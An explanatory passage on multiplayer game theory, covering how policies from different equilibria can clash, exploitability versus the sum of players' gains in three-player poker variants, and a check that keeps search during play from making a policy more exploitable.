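Even with two players, policies from different equilibria can do badly together if the payoffs aren't zero-sum. For example, two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. If each driver follows a different equilibrium, they both get 0, even though each policy is a best response in the equilibrium it came from.

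In multiplayer games, researchers still measure how much each player could gain by changing policy alone, but this only shows how close a policy profile is to equilibrium. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) calls the largest of these gains exploitability. Its algorithm instead reduces the sum of the gains, which changes more smoothly as the policies change. In three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, this brought the largest gain down to 0.0016, compared with 0.0236 when the algorithm reduced the largest gain directly. Ganzfried knew of no exact algorithm that could solve this game, even though each player has only 20 information sets.

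The largest gain can change even when the sum of the gains does not. Li and Huang describe a case in which one player's possible gain falls from 1 to 0 while another's rises from 1 to 2. The sum stays at 2, but the largest gain doubles. They use the largest gain and distinguish it from MacQueen and Wright's "vulnerability", which measures how much a policy loses when the other players change their policies. Vulnerability is closer to what the second player in the table needs to know.

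Searching during play also becomes riskier with more players. In two-player zero-sum games, a program can use proven methods to improve its policy for part of the game without becoming more exploitable, but this guarantee fails with three or more players. In the example, if the first player's search replaced passing with attacking, that player's payoff wouldn't change, but the largest gain available to any player would rise from 0 to 1 because the second player would now want to duck.

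Li and Huang therefore calculate an upper limit on how much each change could increase the largest gain, and keep the old policy if the limit is too high. In three-player tests without this check, the search increased the largest gain by more than a small tolerance in 80% of changes in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc hold'em. The check rejected all the harmful changes. When they applied it to a standard search method, it accepted 86% of the changes in Leduc but only 41% in Kuhn poker. With six players, the check took 27.2 seconds, while the search took 170 minutes.
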